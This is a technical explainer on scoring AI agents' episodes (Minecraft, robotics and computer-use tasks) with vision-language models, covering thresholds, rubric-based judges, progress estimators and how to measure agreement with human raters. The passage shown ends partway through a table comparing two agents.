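| Episode | $P$ at each moment | Mean DIRECT | Sum of DELTA | Best moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief match | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Match at the end | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
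| Match throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weak match throughout | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.4 |

Whether the brief match is a success depends on the task. If the task was to find an ocean, the agent succeeded at the third moment, before it walked on, so the score at the best moment gives the right answer. The mean would penalise the agent for searching, and the sum of DELTA would penalise it for leaving.

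If the task was to hold a pose, the agent failed, because it held the pose for only a quarter of the episode. The mean is the natural choice for such a task, but it gives almost the same score to a brief strong match and a weak match throughout. The share of moments at which $P$ exceeds 0.5 would distinguish them, at 25% for the brief match and 0% for the weak one. This measure is also closer to the half-the-time rule that Rocamonde and colleagues' human rater applied.

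When the task is to leave a finished house, the last moment matters most. Scoring an episode by its best moment would pass an agent that built the house and then burned it down. Summing DELTA would not, but it gives 0 to an episode that matches the goal from start to finish, and a low score to an agent that builds a good house and then looks at the sky. For building tasks, it would probably be better to record a few seconds of the finished house from fixed angles and score only those.

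*Large Reward Models* (2026) evaluates progress and completion separately. One version of a generative model compares an earlier frame with a later one and outputs +1, 0 or −1, much like a coarse DELTA. Another version judges whether the robot has finished.

Best-moment scores also tend to rise with the length of the episode, because a longer video offers more chances for a misleadingly high score. If a failed episode had a 1% chance of such a score in each of 100 independent stretches of video, it would get at least one 63% of the time. Neighbouring stretches share most of their frames, so the real figure would be lower, but comparing a 30-second episode with a ten-minute one would still be unfair. Baumli and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, because it ends the episode as a success the first time $P$ exceeds a threshold, so a single misleading frame can make a failed episode count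 as a success.

### Setting the threshold by clustering

Reporting a success rate requires a threshold score at which an episode passes. For each of their four creative tasks, Fan and colleagues had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. They computed MineCLIP's reward at every step, averaged it over each episode, and sorted the 200 averages into two groups with *K-means clustering*. This method starts with two centres, assigns each score to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. The threshold is the midpoint between the two final centres.

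For example, the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 form two groups with centres at 0.10 and 0.60, so the threshold is 0.35.

Fan and colleagues do not say in their evaluation appendix whether they computed the step rewards with DIRECT, DELTA or some other formula. They list DELTA as the formula for training agents on these tasks, but they may have used a different one for evaluation. The choice changes what the verdict measures. The average of DIRECT depends on how long the agent keeps a portal in view, while the average of DELTA depends only on the number of steps and the value of $P$ at the first and last steps. If $P$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, DELTA averages 0.0016 over 500 steps but 0.0008 over 1,000. Anyone reproducing the metric should try both formulas.

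K-means does not use the human labels. The team uses them only to make the set half successes and half failures, and later to check the verdicts. K-means finds the two groups that best divide the scores, whatever causes the division. If MineCLIP scored daytime episodes much higher than night-time ones, the threshold could end up separating day from night.

This becomes a serious problem if someone refits the threshold on each new agent's episodes. If an agent fails six times, with scores of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, the centres are 0.06 and 0.16 and the threshold is 0.11. Three of the six failures pass, so the measured success rate is 50%, although all six would have failed at the earlier threshold of 0.35. Unless all the scores are identical, K-means always puts at least one episode on each side of the threshold, so the success rate can never be 0% or 100%, even for an agent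 that always fails or always succeeds.

A few real successes don't solve the problem. Suppose 100 failures have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and a single success scores 0.6. K-means gets a tighter fit by splitting the failures than by putting the success in a group of its own. The threshold lands just above 0.2, so nearly half of the failures are counted as successes.

Fan and colleagues probably did not refit the threshold for each agent. Agents trained with plain CLIP scored 0.0% on "dig a hole", and refitting the threshold on their episodes would have produced a result above zero unless every episode had the same score.

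### Setting the threshold with human labels

Alternatively, the user can choose the threshold using episodes that people have labelled, and then keep it fixed. Suppose four successful episodes score 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and six failed ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.25 passes all four successes and two of the failures, while a threshold of 0.45 passes no failures but misses one success. With the labels, the user can count both kinds of mistake at each threshold and choose according to which is worse. Clustering does not offer this choice. Generative models allow the same trade-off. For example, *VLAW* (2026) raises the threshold for a "yes" to reduce false positives.

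Baumli and colleagues varied their threshold over a fixed set of episodes from the simulated house and plotted *precision* against *recall*. Precision is the share of passed episodes (or, in their case, frames) that are true successes, and recall is the share of true successes that pass. In the example above, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.45 increases precision from 67% to 100% and reduces recall from 100% to 75%. Baumli and colleagues got their labels from the simulator, which tracked every object's position, but an open-ended task would need human labels.

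Using the labels to choose a threshold also risks overfitting, which clustering mostly avoids. If a team tries many thresholds on 200 episodes, keeps the one that agrees best with the labels, and reports the agreement on the same 200 episodes, the reported agreement will be somewhat too high. The team needs a second labelled set to measure agreement fairly.

However the threshold is set, it is valid only for the exact setup that produced the scores. In the haunted-house example, changing three negative prompts lowered $P$ from 0.92 to 0.24 for the same video, which would turn a pass into a fail at most reasonable thresholds. A new temperature, a different way of combining moments or a longer episode can have the same effect.

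Setting a separate threshold for each of MineDojo's 1,560 creative tasks would take 312,000 labels, at 200 labelled episodes per task. Judging one agent by hand on every task would take half as many, at the recommended 100 episodes each, so separate thresholds would save labelling only for someone who planned to test at least three agents.

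## Scoring video with a generative model and a rubric

Contrastive scorers require the user to set a threshold for every task, because a similarity of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. A generative vision-language model can instead judge the episode against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria that define each score. If 5 out of 5 always means that the agent met every requirement, the user can use the same threshold for "dig a hole" and "build a haunted house". This only works if the model applies the rubric consistently, which the user has to check.

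### Criteria, evidence and five levels

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Minecraft benchmark with 3,452 basic tasks and a scorer called AutoEval. The team found MineDojo's creative tasks hard to use because some are duplicates ("build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal") and the team considers many others unsolvable even for people.

AutoEval starts by giving the task description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads text and images. Before it sees any video, GPT-4o writes criteria for the task in six dimensions:

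| Dimension | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Task progress | Completing the steps the task requires |
| Action control | Avoiding unrelated actions |
| Material usage | Choosing and using suitable materials |
| Task efficiency | Avoiding needless repetition |
| Error recognition | Noticing and correcting mistakes |
| Creative attempts | Finding inventive approaches |

For the haunted house, the task progress criteria might require walls and a roof, a run-down look, and a zombie inside. The team added this step because GPT-4o scored videos less accurately without it.

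The software then takes one frame in every 30 from the recording, or one every 1.5 seconds at MineRL's frame rate, so ten minutes of building become 400 images. Unlike MineCLIP, AutoEval can therefore follow the construction of a whole house, although it can miss anything that happens between sampled frames.

GPT-4o receives the frames and the criteria. For each dimension, it cites evidence from the video, explains its judgement and picks one of five levels: very poor (0), poor (0.25), fair (0.5), good (0.75) or excellent (1).

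Suppose the agent builds a convincing ruin but never gets a zombie into it. GPT-4o might cite a frame showing the empty interior and give 0.5 for task progress. The same episode could earn 1 for efficiency and 1 for materials, so averaging all six dimensions would overstate how much of the task the agent completed. Zheng and colleagues use only task progress when they compare agents task by task.

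Even average task progress doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that finishes half of its attempts and makes no progress in the other half averages 0.5, and so does one that always gets halfway. A success rate would have to be reported separately, as the share of episodes that reach a fixed level, probably 1.

The cited evidence makes mistakes easier to find. If GPT-4o cites a zombie in a frame that shows only a green bush, a reader can catch the error in seconds, whereas a similarity of 0.3 gives the reader nothing to check. But GPT-4o both writes the criteria and applies them, so a misreading of the task will probably affect both steps. It would be sensible to have a person read the criteria once per task, and then to keep the criteria and the model version fixed for every agent. Zheng and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In their tests, AutoEval agreed with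 experienced players much more often than MineCLIP did.

### Asking whether the agent succeeded

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked the model simpler questions in an earlier paper, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. The questions, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", allowed only yes or no as an answer. They used Flamingo, an early generative vision-language model from DeepMind, and trained it further on human labels.

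Human raters marked the first frame at which the agent had completed the task. A majority vote settled disagreements about whether the agent had succeeded, and the median of the marked frames became the moment of success. The team then cut each episode into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames from each. The correct answer for a clip was "yes" if it ended in a state of success, and "no" otherwise.

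The team used two rules to turn these answers into a verdict on the whole episode. For robot tasks that end in a particular state, such as a gear in its place, the first clip had to get a "no" and the last clip a "yes". In a simulated house, where the task could be a behaviour, a "yes" for any clip was enough. Like a best-moment score, the second rule favours longer episodes.

The training data for the simulated house alone came from 546,887 episodes. Few teams could collect that many labels for a new environment. A yes-or-no answer also gives little information about failures, since an empty field and a haunted house without a zombie both get a "no".

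### Reading the probability of "True"

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the choosing and use the probability as the score. Their prompt shows the video, states that it shows a robot completing the task, asks whether the statement is true, and breaks off where the answer should begin. If $p$ is the probability that the next token is "True", the score is

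$$r = \ln p$$

A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.6. To follow the robot's progress, the software repeats the query on longer and longer stretches of the video, each starting from the first frame. The method works with existing models without further training.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring an episode by the probability the model assigned to the words of the instruction itself, but this worked less well. They suspect that the word "apple" in "peel the apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it. Contrastive scorers have much the same problem with objects.

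On 150 successful robot episodes, TOPReward's average score was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The score depends on the instruction, but a typical success gets a probability far below 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 could fail many good episodes. Like similarity scores, TOPReward therefore needs a threshold based on labelled episodes. Instructions from other tasks are also easier to reject than near misses.

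For their progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale each episode so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Even a failed episode reaches 1 at its highest-scoring moment, so the rescaled curve doesn't show whether the episode succeeded. To detect success, they measure how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" grows during the episode, and combine that with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the full video.

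Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect TOPReward's performance. For example, adding the chat format that open models normally receive, with markers around each speaker's turn, can make it much worse. Google's interface for Gemini imposes such a format, which may be why TOPReward ordered frames less accurately with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

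### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that asking the model directly what percentage of the task is complete at each frame fails when the frames are in order. The model tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot does, perhaps because it learned from ordered videos and treats the order as a clue to progress.

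Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the video's frames. The model receives 30 of them and scores each with a whole number from 0 to 100. Its earlier scores remain in its input, which helps keep the scores consistent. The first frame stays in place as a reference point, because many videos look just as plausible backwards. Without that frame, the model could not distinguish a robot opening a drawer from one closing it.

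Ma and colleagues measure the result with *Value-Order Correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. If four frames, put back in their true order, have estimates of 0, 40, 20 and 90, the middle two are swapped and the VOC is 0.8. Estimates of 0, 4, 2 and 9 also give 0.8, although they imply that the robot has barely started.

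The team also uses a low VOC as a sign of a poor episode, since repeated attempts produce similar frames that are hard to put in order. This may detect a robot that keeps dropping a cup, but it may miss an agent that steadily builds an ordinary house when the task was to build a haunted one.

Whether GVL or TOPReward works better can depend on the model. Chen and colleagues compared them on successful episodes from Open X-Embodiment, the collection of robot recordings that Alakuijala and colleagues also used. With Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL had an average VOC of 0.22 and TOPReward 0.87. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better, averaging 0.57 to TOPReward's 0.43.

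### Making failures out of successes

Almost all of the roughly one million robot demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment are successes. A scorer trained only on these could learn to give every episode full marks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failure examples from successes without filming anything new, mainly by keeping the video and changing the instruction.

One example video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove. A vision-language model first describes the video in detail. Language models then propose other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. The robot would deserve some credit for moving the pepper if the instruction had been to put it on the shelf, but none if the instruction had been to clean the pot.

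The scores follow a fixed rubric, which considers only the final state:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change towards the goal |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

The original instruction gets a 5 and cleaning the pot gets a 1. The shelf instruction is harder to score because the robot moved the right object but put it in the wrong place, which could be a 2 or a 3. The haunted house without a zombie is a 3 if the zombie is a major requirement and a 4 if it is a minor one. A user who counts only 5s as successes can ignore these borderline cases, but they affect the average score.

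Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction. A video that ends with the pepper in mid-air, for example, shows partial progress. A vision-language model then checked every altered example and discarded those whose instruction did not fit the scene or whose score did not fit the rubric.

Some real failures came from RoboArena, a set of robot trials that people had scored from 0 to 100. The team converted those scores to the five levels. It then trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the finished set of 45,072 episode-score pairs. The larger version ranked first of 22 models on the team's own test set, for which people had checked every label.

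To see what the altered examples contributed, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter version without some of them. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one:

| Training data | Error on all test episodes | Error on RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
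| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

With all the data, the model was off by a little less than one level on average, compared with about one and a half levels without the altered examples.

The improvement did not extend to RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and all three versions had trained on its real failures, so the altered examples may have had little to add. The failures in the rest of the test set were made the same way as the training examples, so the large improvement shows that the model learned to spot mismatched instructions and unfinished videos. It doesn't show how well the model would judge a robot that fumbles an object if the training data contained no real failures by that type of robot. Many people who want to use such a scorer won't have those failures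 to train on.

The recipe could also supply realistic near misses, which narrated Minecraft videos lack. For example, a recording of someone building an ordinary house could be paired with the haunted-house task. Someone would first have to establish what the recording shows, though, because a YouTube clip doesn't come with a reliable instruction to change.

### Using elapsed time as the label

*Large Reward Models* describes an easier way to get training labels. The method samples 11 frames at equal intervals from a successful video and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This assumes that the task is half done halfway through the video. Nobody has to watch the videos, so it was simple to combine 24 sources of robot, human and simulated footage.

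The assumption fails whenever progress is uneven. Zhang and colleagues point to long waits, searches and careful alignment, when little changes, and to retries and reversals, which set the robot back. Suppose a player spends the first four minutes of a ten-minute video gathering wood, tears down a crooked wall in the seventh minute, and lets the zombie in during the last five seconds. At four minutes the building site is still empty but gets a label of 0.4, and the labels keep rising while the wall comes down. Only the last of the 11 sampled frames could show the zombie, so the model gets little training signal that the zombie is essential.

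The trained model's estimates were off by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.378 for the same model without this training. If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, always answering 0.5 would give a smaller average error, 0.273. An estimate of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the task is 70% complete, but the estimates still contained useful information. In simulated episodes, they rose and fell with the simulator's own measure of the task, and the correlation within episodes averaged 0.58 on one set and 0.67 on another.

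Training on these labels barely improved the version that judges whether the robot has finished, which was right 69.4% of the time with the training and 69.2% without it.

To score a real robot's episode, the team takes up to ten frames, half of them from near the end, and averages the three highest estimates. This average is less affected by one misleading frame than the single highest estimate would be, and less affected by an arm blocking the camera at the end than the last frame's estimate would be.

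Annotators can correct the time labels with a little work. Zhang and colleagues describe methods in which annotators mark only the boundaries between stages, and software fills in the values between them. For the haunted house, someone might set the finished walls at 0.4, the roof at 0.7 and the zombie at 1, however long each took. *Large Reward Models* lists newer scorers that also tie progress to the steps or stages of a task, including ProcVLM and SARM2.

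### Comparing two episodes

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses elapsed time as a label for expert videos, but corrects for operators who sometimes keep recording after the robot has finished. The team checked ten episodes from each source to find where the task ended.

Failed episodes have no sensible time labels, and scoring them frame by frame is expensive. Robometer learns from them through comparisons instead. During training, the model sees two videos and one instruction and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

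- A success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The other video also gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- A clip from a successful video and a version of it with part of the footage reversed, so that the robot puts the pepper in the pot and then takes it out again. The progress labels fall during the reversed part.

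Each video contributes eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue. After training, the model can also score a single video, giving a progress estimate and a success prediction for each frame.

Robometer penalizes a mismatch between video and instruction more heavily than RoboReward does. If the instruction was "put the pepper on the shelf" and the robot put the pepper in the pot, Robometer would give it 0, with no credit for picking up the right object. The difference hardly matters for a metric that counts only full successes.

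Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without the comparisons and tested them on new footage from three institutions. *Kendall's tau* measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful episodes of the same task. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order.

| Training | VOC on successful videos | Kendall's tau across episodes |
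|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The comparisons and failures doubled the model's ability to rank episodes by quality but barely changed its VOC. A high VOC on successful videos is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can recognise a failure, even though papers on progress scorers often report VOC first.

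Published VOC figures also differ on which scorer is better. Liang and colleagues report 0.94 for Robometer and 0.40 for TOPReward, while Chen and colleagues report 0.86 and 0.94. Both teams ran TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B, but each used its own footage and a slightly different version of VOC. TOPReward's sensitivity to prompt format may explain part of the gap, although neither paper tests this. Anyone choosing between the two scorers could compare them on a sample of their own episodes.

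### Cost, explanations and labels

The methods differ in what they need before they can score anything, and in what they return:

| Method | Labels for training | What the user gets | Work per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEval | None | Levels in six dimensions, with evidence and reasons | A long written answer |
| Flamingo with a success question | Human labels, in very large numbers | Yes or no | A short answer per clip |
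| TOPReward | None | A number for each stretch of video | One query per stretch, with no writing |
| GVL | None | A percentage for each frame | 30 numbers in one answer |
| RoboReward | Mostly made by models, some human scores | A level from 1 to 5 | One short answer |
| *Large Reward Models* (progress) | Elapsed time | A value from 0 to 1 for each frame | A short answer per frame |
| Robometer | Elapsed time and automatic comparisons | Progress and success for each frame | One query per moment, with no writing |

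Writing explanations takes up much of the computing time. In *Large Reward Models*, a progress estimate took about 0.36 seconds on one graphics card, while comparing two frames took about 7 seconds, mostly because the model wrote out its reasoning first. At one query per episode, testing an agent on all of MineDojo's creative tasks would take about 16 hours with progress estimates and 300 hours with frame comparisons, compared with 2,600 hours for human raters. Judging a house properly takes more than one query or many more frames, so the computing times would be longer in practice.

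An agent may need a training reward millions of times, so 7 seconds per query is usually too slow. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and calling a large one only at important or uncertain moments. A metric requires only one judgement per episode, so there is time to generate the explanation. On a sample of 30 episodes, Zheng and colleagues found that AutoEval was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human labelling.

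A progress curve can partly replace a written explanation because it shows when something went wrong. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot drops a marker while carrying it towards a pen holder, and Robometer's progress estimate falls sharply at that point. A reviewer can use the curve to find the right second of video but still has to work out what happened.

AutoEval's approach is probably the best starting point for an open-ended Minecraft task, because it needs no training data and its mistakes are fairly easy to inspect. A robotics lab that scores thousands of similar episodes has more reason to use a dedicated scorer like RoboReward or Robometer, and to train it further on the lab's own failures.

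## Testing a scorer against human labels

The same scorer can look excellent in one test against human labels and mediocre in another, even though its error rates haven't changed. The result depends on which episodes the tester picks, how the raters work and which measure of agreement the tester reports.

### Choosing the episodes

The test episodes should resemble the ones the scorer will judge later, with the same tasks, the same recording settings and agents of similar skill. A random sample of the agents' own episodes does this best, but test sets often aren't random samples. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for scorers of agents that operate desktop software, balances successes and failures. It leaves out tasks that no agent completed and tasks that at least eight agent configurations completed. This provides enough episodes to test the scorer on both successes and failures, but the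 *base rate*, the share of true successes, no longer matches that of any real agent. Fan and colleagues' sets of 100 successes and 100 failures have the same artificial base rate.

The failures also need to be varied, because different agents fail in different ways. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test set for scorers of computer-using agents, with 1,019 episodes from four families of models. The set excludes runs that froze or lost their network connection, so that equipment faults aren't counted as agent failures.

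Recall is hard to estimate when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 episodes contains about ten successes, so each one the scorer misses lowers its measured recall by about ten percentage points. The tester can add successes from elsewhere, as long as they report the scorer's errors on successes and failures separately.

### Instructing the raters

Two raters can watch the same video of a haunted house and disagree because they apply different rules. The labeling instructions should specify whether a hole in the roof matters and whether the zombie must still be inside at the end.

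The BASALT contest, in which people judged Minecraft agents on four tasks, had instructions of this kind. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reproduces them. An agent looking for a cave is not allowed to dig down from the surface. An agent building a house must not harm the village, and the instructions list examples, such as damaging farms or taking animals from existing pens.

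Sun and colleagues set an unusually strict rule that raters had to fail any agent that gave the right answer without having obtained or checked it on the computer. The team put the same rule in the prompt for the models it tested. Otherwise, a model could have lost marks for breaking a rule it had never received.

Raters should watch the whole episode without knowing the scorer's verdict. They also need a way to mark an episode as unclear, since otherwise they have to guess, and their guesses can't be told apart from other labels.

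### BASALT and its judges

In BASALT, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point in the same world, then said which had done better or called a draw. Comparing agents, instead of judging each one separately, avoids having to decide how much partial credit to give for something like a half-built house.

The organisers turned the answers into a ranking with *TrueSkill*, a rating system that keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of the uncertainty in it. Beating a strong agent raises the estimate more than beating a weak one, and each result moves it less as the uncertainty shrinks. To combine the four tasks, they rescaled each agent's estimate $x$ on a task, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all agents' estimates on that task:

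$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

The 1 in the denominator stops a task on which all agents perform about equally from deciding the contest through tiny differences.

Reliable rankings took many human labels. The contest's original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), estimated that human judging would cost about $100 per submission. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first contest needed thousands of comparisons for a reasonably stable ranking, and that a rerun might still have reordered the top three teams. A public leaderboard with too few comparisons had ranked the teams completely differently. Scores can't be compared from year to year because each one is relative to the other agents in its group.

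For the 2022 contest, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers who had a long record of accepted work and had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. Workers had to give a written reason for every choice, and the organisers read the reasons to find duplicates and irrelevant text. They removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues recommend asking for written reasons in future contests because the reasons helped so much with this filtering.

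In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues released these comparisons as a dataset with the videos. It covers 17 agents, including two expert human players, a baseline trained to copy human play, and an agent that acts at random. The random agent is a check on the judges, because it should do badly on every question except which player caused the least harm.

The judging took 273 hours, or about five minutes per comparison, partly because the workers also answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human. Unlike a single verdict, those answers show that the winning team's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures.

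Anyone with a scorer can run it on the BEDD videos and count how often it gives the higher score to the video the judges preferred. These preferences are less useful for testing pass-or-fail verdicts, since an agent can win a comparison just by failing less badly. The dataset's questions about concrete achievements, such as whether a player found a cave, are better for that. The paper doesn't report how often two judges agreed about the same pair of videos, so it is hard to say how much agreement to expect from a scorer.

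### How far raters agree with one another

Measuring how often human labellers agree requires at least two people to label some of the same episodes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains expert labels for 1,302 episodes of agents using websites. A second annotator labelled one agent's episodes on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and agreed with the original labels of success or failure 89.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues had three people label every episode, and two senior reviewers discussed each episode where the three disagreed. The whole process took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per episode in the final set.

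The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when successes are rare. If two raters each pass 5% of the episodes, they can disagree on at most 10% of them. They will therefore agree on at least 90%, even if they never pass the same episode. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two raters who each pass 5%, $p_e$ is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.58.

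The second annotator checked episodes from one agent, and Lù and colleagues' experts passed about 42% of that agent's episodes. If the second annotator passed about the same share, chance agreement was 51% and kappa was about 0.78.

Agreement between people is a useful reference point for a scorer. In Zheng and colleagues' Minecraft test, the correlation between two raters' scores for task progress was 0.83, and the correlation between their scorer, AutoEval, and the raters was 0.78. For creativity, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.63. AutoEval therefore matches the raters less closely on creativity, but the raters also agree less with each other, and the gap between the two correlations is about the same for both measures.

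A scorer can agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another. If three raters each label 90% of episodes correctly and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82%. A perfect scorer would match a single rater on 90% and the majority vote of all three on about 97%. A scorer will therefore usually look better against a consensus than against single labels. A fair comparison tests the scorer and a human rater against the same labels.

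### Measures for pass-or-fail verdicts

Each of the common measures answers a different question:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the episodes the scorer passed are true successes? |
| Recall | What share of the true successes did the scorer pass? |
| F1 | Are precision and recall both high? |
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts are right? |
| Balanced accuracy | How often is the scorer right if successes and failures count equally? |
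| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed what chance would give? |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the successes that the scorer passes and the failures that it fails.

The table shows how a hypothetical scorer that is right on 95% of successes and 95% of failures performs on a balanced test set and on episodes from a weak agent that succeeds 5% of the time.

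| | 100 successes, 100 failures | 100 successes, 1,900 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 95 | 95 |
| Failures passed | 5 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| True success rate | 50% | 5% |
| Reported success rate | 50% | 9.5% |

The scorer has the same error rates in both columns. The weak agent fails so often that the 5% of failures the scorer wrongly passes equal the number of successes it recognises. Half of the passes are therefore wrong, and the reported success rate is almost double the true one. An F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test set is thus a poor guide to how the scorer will do on an agent that rarely succeeds. Accuracy and balanced accuracy don't reflect the problem either, because both stay at 0.95 in both columns.

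The reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. In the right-hand column, recall is 0.95 and precision is 0.50, so a true rate of 5% is reported as 9.5%. The same formula applies to coded checks. Lù and colleagues compared the official checks of several web benchmarks with their experts' labels and found a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The checks passed only about two thirds as many episodes as the experts did, because the checks rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

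A scorer can also get a high F1 without distinguishing successes from failures. On a balanced set, a scorer that passes every episode has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. If 80% of the test episodes are successes, its F1 rises to 0.89. In both cases, its kappa is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

A tester should compare a scorer's accuracy with that of a scorer that gives the same answer for every episode. Sun and colleagues did this for OSReward-Hard, a set of 284 difficult episodes of which about 70% are failures. The most accurate of the 27 models they tested was right on 69.7%, about the same as a scorer that marks every episode as a failure. Balanced accuracy separates the two, at 69.7% for the model and 50% for the constant scorer.

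Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because developers often use such models to pick out successful episodes for training, and every false positive (a failure scored as a success) then trains the agent on a failed episode. Precision alone is not enough when a scorer is used to measure success rates, because missed successes distort the rate too. The most useful figures to publish are recall on successes and recall on failures, as Sun and colleagues do. Readers can then calculate precision, F1 and kappa for the base rate they expect, provided the scorer makes mistakes at similar rates on their own episodes.

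### Measures for graded scores and comparisons

Scorers that give partial credit need other measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Kendall's tau shows how well they agree on the order of the episodes, and the mean absolute error is the average gap between the two scores for an episode. The table compares three invented scorers on five episodes that human raters scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

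| Scorer | Scores | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Y | 0.25, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

X has perfect correlations, but it gives half credit to an episode in which the agent achieved nothing. A user who counts only a score of 1 as success would conclude from its scores that the agent never succeeded. X is still good for picking the best of several attempts. Y has the smallest average error but puts two pairs of neighbouring episodes in the wrong order. Z orders the episodes correctly and identifies the one full success, but it gives almost no credit for partial progress.

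*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the same episode as the human rater. Y gets 8 of the 10 pairs right, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.60 here. Pairwise accuracy suits data like BEDD's, where people compared videos without giving them scores.

A scorer's accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. One team in the first BASALT contest trained a scorer that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but Shah and colleagues report that using it as a reward did not visibly improve the team's agent. The team had generated the preferences automatically, with rules such as always ranking clips of human players above clips of agents, and clips of agents above clips of random play. A model can probably get many such pairs right by recognising human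 play, without learning what a finished house looks like.

### When a scorer ranks agents in the wrong order

People who use a scorer as a metric often want to know which of two agents is better. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, and the scorer passes a share $R$ of its successes and a share $F$ of its failures, the reported rate is

$$pR + (1-p)F$$

Suppose agent A succeeds in 30% of episodes and agent B in 25%. The scorer passes 95% of each agent's successes, but it passes 5% of A's failures and 20% of B's.

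| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
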